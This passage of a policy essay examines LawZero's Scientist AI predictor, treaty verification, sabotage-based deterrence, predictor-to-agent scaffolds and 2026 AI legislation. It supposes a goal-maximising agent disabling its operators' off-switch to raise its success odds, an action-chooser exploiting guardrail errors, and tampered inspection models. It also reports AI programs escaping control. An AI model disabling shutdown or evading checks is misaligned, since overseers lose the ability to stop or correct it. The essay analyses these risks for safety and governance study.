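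Publishing the inspecting model would let both sides study it, but a cheat could also test code against it privately until the model wrongly approved some. Keeping the model secret prevents this but requires each side to trust whoever holds it. As a compromise, the countries could publish the training recipe, train the inspector jointly in the neutral data centre, and keep its parameters there. Each country could record a commitment for every step, so that neither could secretly replace the model. Harack and colleagues suggest similar measures for the inspectors' tests, such as having neutral countries check them and comparing the results of tests that different countries wrote.

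Each side could instead use its own inspecting model. If an alarm required both models to agree, a dishonest government could program its model to block every alarm. If one model were enough, it could program its model to raise false alarms. It is probably safer to let either model trigger an inspection by people, and to punish only after the inspectors confirm a violation. A tampered model could then waste the inspectors' time but could not determine whether anyone is found guilty. This rule also gives the AI a smaller role, which may be what persuades suspicious governments to accept it.

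### Deterrence by sabotage

Catching a violator achieves little if nobody acts. MIRI's draft treaty starts with diplomacy and sanctions, and allows members to disrupt a dangerous project if those fail. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of sabotage would restrain states even without a treaty.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state that builds a superintelligence could dominate everyone else if it keeps control of it, and that everyone may die if it loses control. Other powerful states would therefore attack the project before it finished, and a state that expects this has less reason to start. Unlike the nuclear doctrine, which threatens revenge after an attack, MAIM threatens to disable a project before it succeeds.

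Attackers would escalate in stages, first spying, then secretly corrupting training runs, then launching open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and finally bombing data centres or threatening other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on these stages in advance, build data centres far from cities, and use inspections to separate dangerous projects from ordinary commercial ones. Their main example of a project worth stopping is one in which AI systems design their successors without human involvement.

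Critics doubt that states could tell when to attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a scenario in which China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service and the United States mistakes this for a bid for superintelligence. It also notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed much less hardware than they expected. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that the proposal lacks clear limits that anyone could monitor, and that sabotage may not stop a determined project.

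By the same rule as for disconnecting a suspicious computer, a state that considers a missed bid for dominance 20 times as bad as a mistaken attack should attack whenever the probability of a real bid is above 4.8%. In the false-alarm example, where each alarm has a 9% chance of being real, the state would attack all 109 flagged projects, about 100 of which would be innocent. Two independent tests would cut the mistaken attacks to about one, but even one could start a war.

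In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. They argue that agreed warnings and inspections would make mistakes less likely, and that deterrence can work without precise limits, as it does for cyberattacks on the American power grid. They also expect the dangerous stage of AI research to last months or years, which would give rivals time to respond. They are probably right that powerful states would spy on and sabotage one another anyway, but the stability they hope for depends on inspections that do not yet exist.

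*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that deterrence also requires a project to be secure enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but open enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage it. That conflicts with locking a model's parameters inside a data centre, which may be the best way to monitor how people use the model. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that deterrence works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that it will probably be temporary because better chips and algorithms make projects harder to find.

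Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND also object that the threat of sabotage may be too weak. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, they argue that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Suppose success is worth 100 to a state, sabotage wastes 5 in spending, and giving up is worth 0. Trying is then worthwhile if the chance of escaping sabotage is above about 5%. Raising the loss from being caught to 50 would raise that threshold to 33%, but it would require threatening much more violence.

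A safe alternative could strengthen deterrence without the extra violence. A state that gives up its agents might be able to use a good predictor instead. If this is worth 40 to the state, it should try for superintelligence only if its chance of escaping sabotage is above 43%, even if it would lose only 5 from being sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence will push states towards agreements that benefit both sides, and a system like Scientist AI would give those states more to agree on.

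The threat of sabotage works best against a few large state projects, and nobody can use it against thousands of unknown people who have downloaded a model. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep dangerous capabilities from such people by tracking chips, protecting model parameters from theft, and having countries agree not to release the parameters of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

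## Whether research on safe predictors speeds up the building of agents

Keeping dangerous model parameters private matters for Scientist AI too, because anyone who has a good predictor can turn it into an agent with a short piece of ordinary code. LawZero's research is supposed to lower b, the chance that somebody builds a dangerous agent, but it might raise b if it makes such predictors available sooner.

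### From predictor to agent

Converting a predictor into an agent needs no further training. A scaffold lists the available actions and queries the predictor for the probability that each one will lead to the goal. It carries out the action with the highest probability, adds the observed result to the next round of queries, and repeats the process until it reaches the goal.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the predictor should treat every question as if it were the first, so that identical questions get identical answers. They want to avoid giving it a lasting memory, which could let it keep track of its own situation and possibly of hidden aims. Feeding its answers and new observations back into the next question would create such a memory. Wiblin recalled in the 80,000 Hours interview that the ease of converting a predictor into an agent was at one point a criticism of the whole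 plan.

The scaffold can also ask about harm. Write x for everything it has recorded so far, a for a possible action, G for reaching the goal, H for causing harm, and θ for the highest acceptable probability of harm. The scaffold then takes

the action a with the largest Q(G | x, a), among those with Q(H | x, a) ≤ θ

Suppose the predictor gives these answers about three possible actions:

| Action | Probability of reaching the goal | Probability of harm |
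|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.001 |

Without a harm limit, the scaffold picks A. With a limit of 0.05, it rules out A and picks B. With a limit of 0.005 it picks C, and with a limit below 0.001 it has to do nothing or ask a person. The predictor's six answers are the same in every case. The limit is one line of code in the scaffold, so it protects people only as long as whoever runs the scaffold keeps it.

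A limit on single actions also lets risk accumulate. An agent that takes 20 actions like B, each with an independent 1% chance of harm, has an 18% chance of causing harm. Keeping the total below 5% would require a limit of about 0.26% per action, which would allow only actions as cautious as C. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that many acceptable outputs could add up to an unacceptable risk. They suggest a risk budget for the whole deployment, which the scaffold would use up gradually, but leave the details to later work.

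Without a limit, the agent can be dangerous even if the predictor is perfectly honest. Suppose the agent has an 88% chance of finishing its task if its operators can switch it off, and a 90% chance if it disables the switch first. The rule picks disabling the switch, although the system has no desire to survive. Bengio and colleagues raised a similar worry in 2025, that asking for plans with a high chance of success might bring back the dangers of training an AI to maximise rewards.

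### LawZero's own agent

LawZero is itself working towards such an agent. The 2026 paper notes that its guarantees "do not preclude" using the predictor inside an agent, but the paper contains no safety case for such a system.

Bengio expects the predictor's safety to carry over mainly because one developer would control both halves of the system. The same neural network would estimate which actions achieve the goal and which cause harm. If someone trained the two parts separately, the part that chooses actions could use past refusals to learn where the guardrail makes mistakes, and then exploit those mistakes. LawZero could instead train them together, so that the system never searches hard for actions in areas where its harm estimates are unreliable. The system would also produce a confidence interval for each estimate. If the estimated chance of harm is 3% but the interval runs from 1%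 to 12%, a scaffold with a 5% limit can still reject the action.

Bengio's other reason is that the mathematical argument for the predictor's safety should also apply to the agent. He told 80,000 Hours that either system would have an exponentially small probability of achieving a "challenging and harmful" goal.

This line of research is promising but much less developed than the argument for the predictor. That argument relies on training that never rewards the system for the effects of its outputs, but an agent is useful only because of its effects. LawZero would have to show that a system can choose actions for their predicted results without acquiring goals that nobody gave it. Even a complete proof would apply only to the agent as LawZero designed it, and somebody else could keep the predictor, change the goal and remove the limit.

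### Agents need predictions anyway

Research on agents already depends on world models, which are learned models of how the world responds to actions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain conditions, an agent needs one.

Their theorem is about agents that can pursue many different goals, each made up of a sequence of up to n steps. The agent does not have to be perfect, but for every such goal its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the true probability that a particular action in one situation leads to another situation. Somebody who can see only which actions the agent chooses for different goals can then estimate P with an error of at most

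√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 10 percentage points for an agent that can manage 51 steps, and about 3 points for one that can manage 501. An agent that is good at long tasks must therefore contain an accurate model, however its developers trained it.

In the proof, the agent faces a series of choices. In each, it can aim for some outcome to happen at most k times in 100 attempts or more than k times, and its first action shows which it has picked. If it prefers "more than k" for every k below 30 and "at most k" from 30 upwards, it behaves as if the outcome has a probability of about 30%. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this method on agents in a small artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. The models they recovered became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals, even though every agent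 failed completely at some goals.

The theorem assumes a finite world with fixed rules, in which every state can be reached from every other, and an agent that sees everything and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their world or choose partly at random. The real world is still far more complicated than even this extended setting. Richens and colleagues also show that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not contain a world model.

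The worry about LawZero is that a good predictor makes it easy to build a capable agent. The theorem shows the converse, that a capable agent implies a good predictor. But Richens and colleagues separately assert that a developer with an accurate world model can work out a good way to pursue any well-defined objective without collecting more experience. LawZero therefore cannot treat research on prediction as separate from research on agents. However, the theorem suggests that companies with capable agents already have much of what a predictor would give them.

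### What developers already do with learned models

Several recent projects have made agents out of predictive models. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) first trained a model to predict what happens next in videos of the game Minecraft. They then trained it to predict the actions and rewards that go with particular tasks. Finally, they let the resulting agent, Dreamer 4, practise inside the model's predictions, adjusting only the small parts of the network that choose actions and estimate how well the agent is doing. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game during training. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

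*World-Gymnast* (2026) applies the same approach to robots. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) applies it to language, using a language model to simulate seven kinds of environment in which agents work. Agents that practised on difficulties created in the simulation did better than agents trained only in real environments.

A developer can also build an agent without changing the predictive model. The system in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) drafts an action, uses a fixed model to predict the outcome, reconsiders the action, acts, and stores the result in memory for the next step. Apart from the harm limit, this loop is close to the one that would turn Scientist AI into an agent.

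Predictions can also help to train an agent that will later work without them. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), a fixed language model predicts how proposed AI experiments would turn out, and its predictions are used to train agents that do AI research. This takes much less compute than running every experiment. A developer could use Scientist AI's probabilities in the same way, as rewards for an ordinary agent. That would be a worse misuse than the simple loop, because the agent might acquire hidden goals from the rewards and learn to exploit the predictor's errors. A guardrail on the predictor would not affect the agent after training.

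These projects make LawZero less responsible for the idea, since developers already had it and do not need a special predictor to use it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains that ordinary language models learn a good deal about the consequences of actions just by predicting text.

However, current models are often not accurate enough. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested an agent that played the board game Diplomacy against six program-controlled opponents. Before each move, a language model predicted the board that would result from each of several candidate actions, and the agent chose the best action. The agent gained more territory as it considered more candidates when the model was given the other players' upcoming moves, but gained almost nothing when the model was not given them. The difficulty was predicting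 the other players, and a system that explains why people say and do things might eventually be better at this. LawZero could therefore help agents most in dealing with people, although Bengio expects the predictor's evidence to be weakest there.

Small gains in accuracy can matter a lot over a long task. If an agent makes a fatal mistake in 1% of its steps, it has about a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step task. If better predictions halve that rate, it has about the same chance of finishing a 138-step task.

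### The incentive to remove the limit

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, gave two reasons to expect people to turn tools into agents. The first, which Yudkowsky had also pointed out, is that speed is commercially valuable. The second is that agents should become better at thinking. Deciding which data to learn from, which calculation to run next, or when to consult a database means choosing an action, so a system that learns to choose well will make better predictions than one that does not.

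The commercial argument has held up well. LawZero partly accepts the argument about thinking, since its design includes a scaffold that can search databases and run programs for the predictor. These narrow actions, which people can inspect, may provide much of the benefit Branwen had in mind, but they would not provide the speed that comes from removing people from the process.

Branwen's commercial argument creates a problem for Bengio's hope that a safe and capable system will win rivals over, because a predictor good enough to persuade rivals is also worth copying without its harm limit. Suppose an ordinary agent succeeds at some kind of task 70% of the time, and a Scientist AI agent with a harm limit, which picks actions like B, does equally well. The capability gap g is then zero, and a rival loses nothing by switching. But once the rival has the predictor, it can remove the limit, pick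 actions like A, and succeed 90% of the time. The rival is now comparing the limited agent with an unlimited version of the same agent, and the gap is 20 points.

A more accurate predictor would not necessarily close this new gap. It would help where it can find actions that are both effective and harmless, and many everyday tasks probably have plenty of those. Where the goal conflicts with the limit, as it does for a company racing its competitors or a government planning an attack, a better predictor also makes the unlimited version more valuable. A legal penalty could still make the limit worth keeping, but inspectors would have to detect the deletion of a line of code, which is much harder than detecting a large training run.

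An agent built on Scientist AI without a harm limit might still be less dangerous than an equally capable agent of the ordinary kind, because it would be less likely to have goals that its owner didn't choose. But this doesn't help if the owner's own goals are harmful. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he now thinks a small group using AI to establish a worldwide dictatorship is probably more likely than an accidental loss of control. Such a group would want an honest and obedient agent with no harm limit.

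LawZero could keep the predictor's parameters on its servers and let outsiders only ask questions. Users could try to run the loop themselves by asking about A, B and C in turn, but the guardrail would check every answer before releasing it. In the 2026 design, the guardrail can also consider a user's earlier questions, so it might detect that a series of harmless questions forms a dangerous plan. This arrangement would fail if somebody stole the parameters, and a rival might also train a model on many of the predictor's answers.

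### How much LawZero adds

The largest American technology companies are spending about 3,000 times as much as the Canadian and German governments have committed to LawZero. If each of LawZero's dollars sped up the development of agents as much as each of the companies' dollars, the governments' whole commitment would make future agents arrive about three hours sooner.

Funding is a poor measure of how much research contributes, though. If LawZero's research were a thousand times as productive per dollar, it would bring agents forward by about four months. Bengio expects Scientist AI to be more capable than current models, which is some reason to take this possibility seriously. Other developers would want its improvements for their agents if he is right. Otherwise, LawZero would do little to speed up agents, but its design would also be less likely to persuade anyone.

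Companies quickly adopted training on people's ratings for commercial use, which is a warning for research on safe predictors. Paul Christiano, one of the technique's inventors, replied to critics in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that simpler methods worked nearly as well at first, and that other developers would increasingly have adopted the technique anyway. His defence applies even better to the simple conversion loop, which other developers already use, but less well to anything that only LawZero is working on, such as training a model to separate what is true from what people say.

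How much LawZero speeds up agents also depends on what it releases:

- Its proofs and its requirements for training are of little direct use to someone building an agent.
- The text-sorting software would be more useful, because it would save other developers some of the work of training a predictor. Only rich organisations could afford to use it for a full-sized model.
- The parameters of a full-sized predictor would let thousands of people build an agent without paying for any training.

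Keeping the parameters private would stop most people who modify open-weight models from turning the predictor into an agent. It would not stop the leading companies, which could train their own predictor from the published method, so LawZero has to rely on laws or persuasion to restrain them. Small models carry much less risk, because a predictor with under ten billion parameters would probably make a poor agent. Researchers could still use it to test LawZero's claims about honesty.

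### Differential development

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002 that people who cannot stop a dangerous technology should try to influence the order in which technologies arrive. This approach, called differential development, means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. *Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) counts a technology as protective if it makes a dangerous one safer, defends against it, or replaces it. Scientist AI could do all three, as a guardrail, an adviser to defenders, and a substitute for agents.

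On this view, LawZero's research can be worthwhile even if it speeds up agents somewhat. Suppose that without the research, dangerous agents would arrive in 48 months and a reliable guardrail in 60, leaving a year without protection. If the research brings the guardrail forward by 18 months and the agents by 3, the guardrail arrives 3 months before the agents. Governments would still have 3 months less to agree on limits.

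The argument is easy to abuse, since almost anyone working on AI can describe their product as protective. It is also harder to apply to LawZero than to a vaccine or a water filter. The guardrail and the unlimited agent would use the same predictor, so LawZero cannot speed up one without speeding up the other. It can only choose which parts to finish and release first.

LawZero plans to begin with small models and a guardrail for agents that other companies have already built. This order is sensible in this respect because it adds protection against existing dangers while giving agent builders little that they lack. A full-sized predictor would offer more protection, but it would also be far more valuable to anyone who wanted to remove the limit. Before training one, LawZero or its government backers would need security good enough to keep the parameters from being stolen, and they would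 need to decide who may run the scaffold. The agent should come last, after LawZero has produced the safety case that its 2026 paper leaves to future work. Commercial pressure favors building the agent sooner, because most customers want an agent.

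## Whether Scientist AI is still needed once governments can restrict agents

One argument holds that Scientist AI would make no difference, whether or not governments can restrict agents. Only laws could stop a leading company from using LawZero's published method to build an agent with no harm limit. But a government able to enforce such a law could presumably restrict dangerous agents of every kind, so nobody would need Scientist AI to stop them. If governments are too weak or too divided to do this, companies will go on building dangerous agents whether or not Scientist AI exists.

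The dilemma about Scientist AI assumes, without saying so, that governments are equally likely to restrict agents with or without a safe alternative. Bengio thinks this is false. The dilemma's reasoning would also rule out nicotine patches, because people who have quit smoking no longer need them and people who still smoke got nothing from them. Patches are still worthwhile because they make people more likely to quit.

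### What a substitute does to the total risk

Suppose that catastrophe has a 2% chance if governments restrict dangerous agents and a 20% chance if they don't. Suppose also that a safe substitute would raise the chance of restriction from 10% to 15%. All of these figures are invented. The total risk without the substitute is

0.10 × 2% + 0.90 × 20% = 18.2%

and with the substitute it is

0.15 × 2% + 0.85 × 20% = 17.3%

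The gain of 0.9 percentage points is the 5-point rise in the chance of restriction multiplied by the 18-point difference between the two risks. Each extra point in the chance of restriction therefore lowers the risk by 0.18 points.

LawZero's research could also make an unrestricted world more dangerous, by giving people a good predictor that they run without a harm limit. There is still an 85% chance of ending up in that world, so a rise of 0.9 / 0.85, or about 1.1 points, in the unrestricted risk would cancel the whole gain. An increase from 20% to 21.1% is small, and nobody can estimate these risks closely enough to rule it out. The table shows how much depends on the assumptions:

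| What Scientist AI changes | Total risk | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of restriction rises to 15% | 17.3% | −0.9 points |
| Chance of restriction rises to 15%, but unrestricted risk rises to 22% | 19.0% | +0.8 points |
| Chance of restriction stays at 10%, but guardrails and better defences cut unrestricted risk to 18% | 16.4% | −1.8 points |
| Chance of restriction falls to 5% | 19.1% | +0.9 points |

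The second half of the dilemma is doubtful too, because if guardrails and better defences work, Scientist AI is useful even if it has no influence on governments. LawZero's progress could make restriction less likely if politicians took it as a sign that researchers would solve the problem without a law. That danger is probably greatest while the design looks promising but is unfinished.

The gain also depends on how well a restriction works. If so many builders evade it that the risk under restriction is 15% instead of 2%, the same rise in the chance of restriction lowers the overall risk by only 0.25 percentage points.

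### Why governments hold back

A safe substitute for agents can make restriction more likely only if governments are holding back partly because they lack one. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that governments are reluctant partly because they fear falling behind other countries, and a competitive safe system would reduce that fear. His other explanation was that most governments imagine future AI as a slightly better version of today's, and so think mainly about productivity. A substitute would do little to change this, because governments that see no danger in agents have no reason to want a replacement for them.

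Both attitudes were visible in 2026. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes President Trump telling the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and rejecting what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Trump evidently expects AI to become very powerful and wants the United States to have it first. An adviser that only provides probabilities would not give him what he wants. LawZero's planned agent might, if it were as capable as its rivals.

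The pressure for restrictions has come mostly from accidents. Common Dreams describes the main American bill as a response to security lapses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose programs had escaped human control. Bengio points to the start of the Covid-19 pandemic as proof that governments can change course very quickly once the public takes a threat seriously. A bad enough accident could therefore raise the chance of restriction by far more than five points without any help from LawZero. A safe design might still influence which law governments passed, because they would be choosing in a hurry from the options available.

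The history of CFCs and matches suggests that substitutes make bans easier to pass, but we can't use it to estimate the size of the effect for AI. Five points is a guess, and the effect could be zero.

### What governments had proposed by December 2026

The strictest of the main proposals was the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September and introduced in Congress later that month. The one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence mainly by capability. A system qualifies if it matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The definition does not require goals, so a sufficiently capable predictor would qualify. It also covers a system that "can easily be modified" to reach that level,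 which could include a predictor that a short piece of code turns into an agent.

The bill would also ban systems with any of six "precursor" traits. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece, the first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and nobody could legally develop, fund or possess a system with it. Roll Call adds that the traits include the ability to deceive people and to help design weapons. A full-sized Scientist AI would probably have the first trait, since one of its three intended uses is to speed up research on safer AI.

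Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill would pause work on any system whose training takes 10²⁵ operations or more while a new Department of Artificial Intelligence wrote its rules. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 50 times this threshold, while Kimi K2.5, which has about the same capability score, took a little over half of it. The pause would stop Bengio from training a predictor on the scale of Grok 4, but a developer could still train something like Kimi K2.5 and turn it into an agent, unless the ban on precursor traits applied.

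This is a problem for Bengio's argument, because a safe substitute can hardly make it easier to pass a law that would also ban the substitute. The law's sponsors could exempt systems built by an approved method, but that would require more intrusive inspections.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that several employees of leading AI companies supported the bill but that it faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. The bill also divided people who want regulation. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who called for an AI agency in Senate testimony in 2023, opposes a permanent ban by one country. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he accepts that the world may need a temporary pause, perhaps for years, until researchers know more about making AI safe. Evidence that a design was safe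 could help decide when to end a temporary pause, but it would make no difference under a permanent ban on capability unless Congress changed the law.

In November, Casar proposed a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then does the same. He thought a "skinny bill" might win some Republican votes. Reason reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. Bengio is also worried about recursive self-improvement, and told Wiblin that companies should stop letting an AI they cannot trust design the next one.

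A ban on self-improvement would let companies keep selling their existing agents, so it would cost them less than a ban on agents and depend less on having a substitute for them. If this is the restriction Congress is most likely to pass, Scientist AI may help less than Bengio hopes.

Other American lawmakers have paid more attention to autonomy. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a 2025 Senate bill called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would set up a programme to assess systems that can work by themselves for long periods and match human thinking in most areas, and that might modify themselves to escape control. This describes dangerous agents more closely than the Sanders and Casar definition does, but the bill would have the programme study such systems and would not ban them.

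British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that AI could soon reach a "dangerous tipping point" at which it improves itself without human direction (Self, *Burnham*, 2026). He proposed an agreement called the Manchester Compact, which Britain would promote during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Its founding principle is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. It sets no limit on capability, and a predictor whose answers people are free to ignore would satisfy the principle more easily than an agent would. But Burnham had made a similar appeal at the United Nations in September, hours after Trump promised there to resist such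 limits (Hits Radio, *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*).

The other international proposals were vaguer. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He left governments to negotiate the limits. Earlier that month, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the agreement has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

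| Proposal | What it would limit | Status in December 2026 | Would it allow a full-sized predictor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Capability, and traits such as automating AI research | Before Congress, with long odds | Probably not |
| Casar's narrower bill | Self-improvement | An idea for the next Congress | Probably, if people direct the research |
| Manchester Compact | AI that people cannot control | Proposed for 2027 | Yes |
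| Guterres's framework | Not yet decided | A call for talks | Unknown |
| Paris Call | Nothing directly | Signed, with no common limits | Yes |

Scientist AI would be most useful as a substitute for agents if the law banned agents but allowed predictors, and none of these proposals does that. LawZero's supporters would have to persuade legislators to draw this distinction as well as engineers to build the system.

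### Bengio's treaty

Under the treaty that Bengio sketched for 80,000 Hours, countries would promise to build advanced AI safely, not to dominate other countries with it, and to share the benefits. A country could still build an agent if it had strong assurances that the agent was safe, but in late 2026 nobody had them. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham that there are "no known methods" for making sure a model consistently does what its developers intend. Until such assurances exist, the promise to build safely would work much like a ban on more advanced AI. Countries would find that promise easier to make if somebody showed that a safe method existed, so this part of the treaty depends on technical research.

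The promises not to dominate other countries and to share AI's benefits would be just as necessary if Scientist AI worked perfectly. A government could still use an obedient AI to conquer its neighbours, and Bengio thinks the world would be unstable if countries did not share the benefits. He therefore says that technical safety is not sufficient, and he spends part of his time on policy. His technical progress has made the political problem seem more urgent to him, because he now sees a way to avoid losing control of AI by accident.

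Bengio would begin with a coalition of perhaps ten governments, mostly democracies, that together pay for the most advanced systems and decide how to use them. If one of them turned bad, the others could outvote it. He hopes the coalition would eventually include the whole world. Wiblin objected that the coalition might oppress other countries, that one member might seize control, and that presidents and prime ministers might use the AI against their own citizens. Bengio replied that the contract between the countries must be clear about its purpose. This answer seems too weak, because a clear contract would not restrain a government that had already taken over the data centre. Hardware that runs only with the approval of several governments would be a better safeguard.

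The coalition would also have little direct effect on b, the chance that somebody builds a dangerous agent, unless the United States and China joined. All seven developers near the frontier in May 2026 were American or Chinese.

### What a predictor would do under a working restriction

If the United States and China successfully restricted dangerous agents but allowed predictors, Scientist AI would have three remaining uses, each with cheaper alternatives.

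Scientist AI could help the restriction last. A law that forbids profitable systems creates constant pressure for repeal. If the chance of repeal is 10% a year, the law has a 35% chance of lasting ten years, and halving the annual chance raises this to 60%. Scientist AI might reduce the pressure by supplying some of the benefits people expect from agents. Bengio suggests in *Introducing LawZero* that it could propose scientific hypotheses in fields such as healthcare and the environment.

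Narrow scientific models can already provide some of these benefits. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins but cannot plan, and training it took a tiny fraction of the computing power that a frontier model needs. Existing chatbots would also remain available under any restriction that applied only to new systems. Neither would be as good as a trustworthy predictor at weighing rival theories across a whole field, but together they might satisfy most patients and voters. Companies that want to automate work and armed forces that fear their rivals would probably push hardest for repeal, and a system that only advises people would not satisfy them.

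Scientist AI could also help deal with violators by weighing inspectors' evidence and helping defend against illegally built agents. Suppose this cut the risk under restriction from 2% to 1.5%. That half-point reduction would be valuable once a restriction was in force. But the chance of restriction is only 15% today, even with a substitute, so the reduction is now worth 0.075 points, a twelfth of the gain from making restriction more likely. Ordinary language models can do part of this work if people check what they flag, and rewards for whistleblowers would cost very little.

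The remaining use for Scientist AI is to find out whether anyone can build a safe agent, and the alternatives are weaker for this purpose. A temporary pause needs a way to decide when to end, and a permanent ban could needlessly deprive people of great benefits if safe agents are possible. Human researchers working with small models are the cheapest option and should come first. But they might need help studying systems more intelligent than themselves, and an honest predictor would be a better helper than current chatbots, which might have hidden goals. It would still have very little evidence about superintelligent agents, since nobody has built one. The law would also have to permit the work, and the Sanders and Casar bill as it stands would ban a predictor for being good enough to speed up this research.

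Governments could also spend the money on diplomacy. Suppose that LawZero's $200 million from Canada and Germany raises the chance of restriction by five percentage points, and that a $10 million programme of talks between American and Chinese officials would raise it by one. The talks would then achieve four times as much per dollar. The two effects and the cost of the talks are also invented, but it is fair to demand such a comparison from LawZero's backers. The $200 million could pay 200 specialists in treaty verification $200,000 a year for five years, and Bengio himself says that too few people are working on verification.

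However, governments could not expect the same result from each of another twenty such programmes, because a shortage of diplomats is not keeping Trump from agreeing to limits. Verification research has more room to grow, and a treaty would need it whether or not Scientist AI succeeds. If LawZero's backers had to choose, verification would be the safer investment, because it makes a restriction more effective without giving anyone a better agent. But they can fund both, since both programmes cost a tiny fraction of what the companies spend on agents.

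## Whether the objection applies to all safety work

Verification does not stop anyone from building a dangerous agent either, unless a government acts on what inspectors find. Nearly all AI safety work has this limitation. If that makes Scientist AI pointless, the rest of that work is pointless too, unless a system without goals has some special disadvantage.

The objection also applies to other safety work. If researchers found a reliable way to align agents, a developer in a hurry could still skip it. A terrorist could use it to get a more obedient agent, if "aligned" means trying to do what the user wants, as Paul Christiano defined it on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021). Interpretability research, which studies the inside of neural networks, might show that a model is deceiving its developer, but only if the developer looks, and it only helps if the developer cares about the answer.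 Tests for dangerous abilities have the same weakness. A company that pauses its own work does not stop its rivals from continuing theirs.

Other safety work can still influence developers outside the project, as a non-agentic predictor like Scientist AI might. A government can make tests compulsory, and inspectors might one day use interpretability to recognise a forbidden agent. Developers could adopt a cheap alignment method without being forced to, and a pause could persuade the public that the danger is real. Anyone who dismisses Scientist AI because rivals can ignore it should also dismiss these approaches or explain how they differ.

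### The alignment tax

"Alignment tax" is AI researchers' term for the extra expense, delay and lost performance that come with making a system safe, compared with a similar system built without safety precautions. Suppose an ordinary agent completes 80% of its tasks at $1 per attempt, and a safer one completes 76% at $1.20. A completed task then costs $1.25 with the ordinary agent and $1.58 with the safer one, a tax of 26%.

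The tax creates the capability gap g, so an alignment method that carries a tax has the same problem as a predictor that carries one. Rivals have little reason to adopt either without a law, a norm or customers who will pay for safety.

Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons include programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic (2026) reported that it had introduced these at reasonable cost and that some other companies had added similar screening. Protecting a model's parameters from the most capable state hackers is much harder. Anthropic quotes RAND's judgement that this level of security is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic kept the affordable safeguards but stopped promising to meet the highest standards alone.

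### What an agent could do that a predictor could not

An aligned agent could take business from dangerous agents by doing the work customers want agents for. It could also speed up its developer's research enough to keep the developer ahead of careless rivals, and it could respond to attacks without waiting for people. A predictor has only part of each advantage because it is designed not to be an agent.

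However, an attempt to align an agent may fail and produce a dangerous one, as with defensive agents. Suppose again that there is a 30% chance that others build a dangerous agent and a 20% chance that such an agent causes a catastrophe, for a risk of 6%. An aligned agent would help defend against this and cut the risk to 3%. But if the alignment fails, a dangerous agent certainly exists, and the risk is 20%. Suppose also that a predictor would cut the risk only to 4.5% but add no danger of its own. The agent is then the better choice only if its alignment has less than about a 9% chance of failing. These figures are invented, and a predictor could fail too, but the example shows why someone unsure about alignment might prefer the less useful system.

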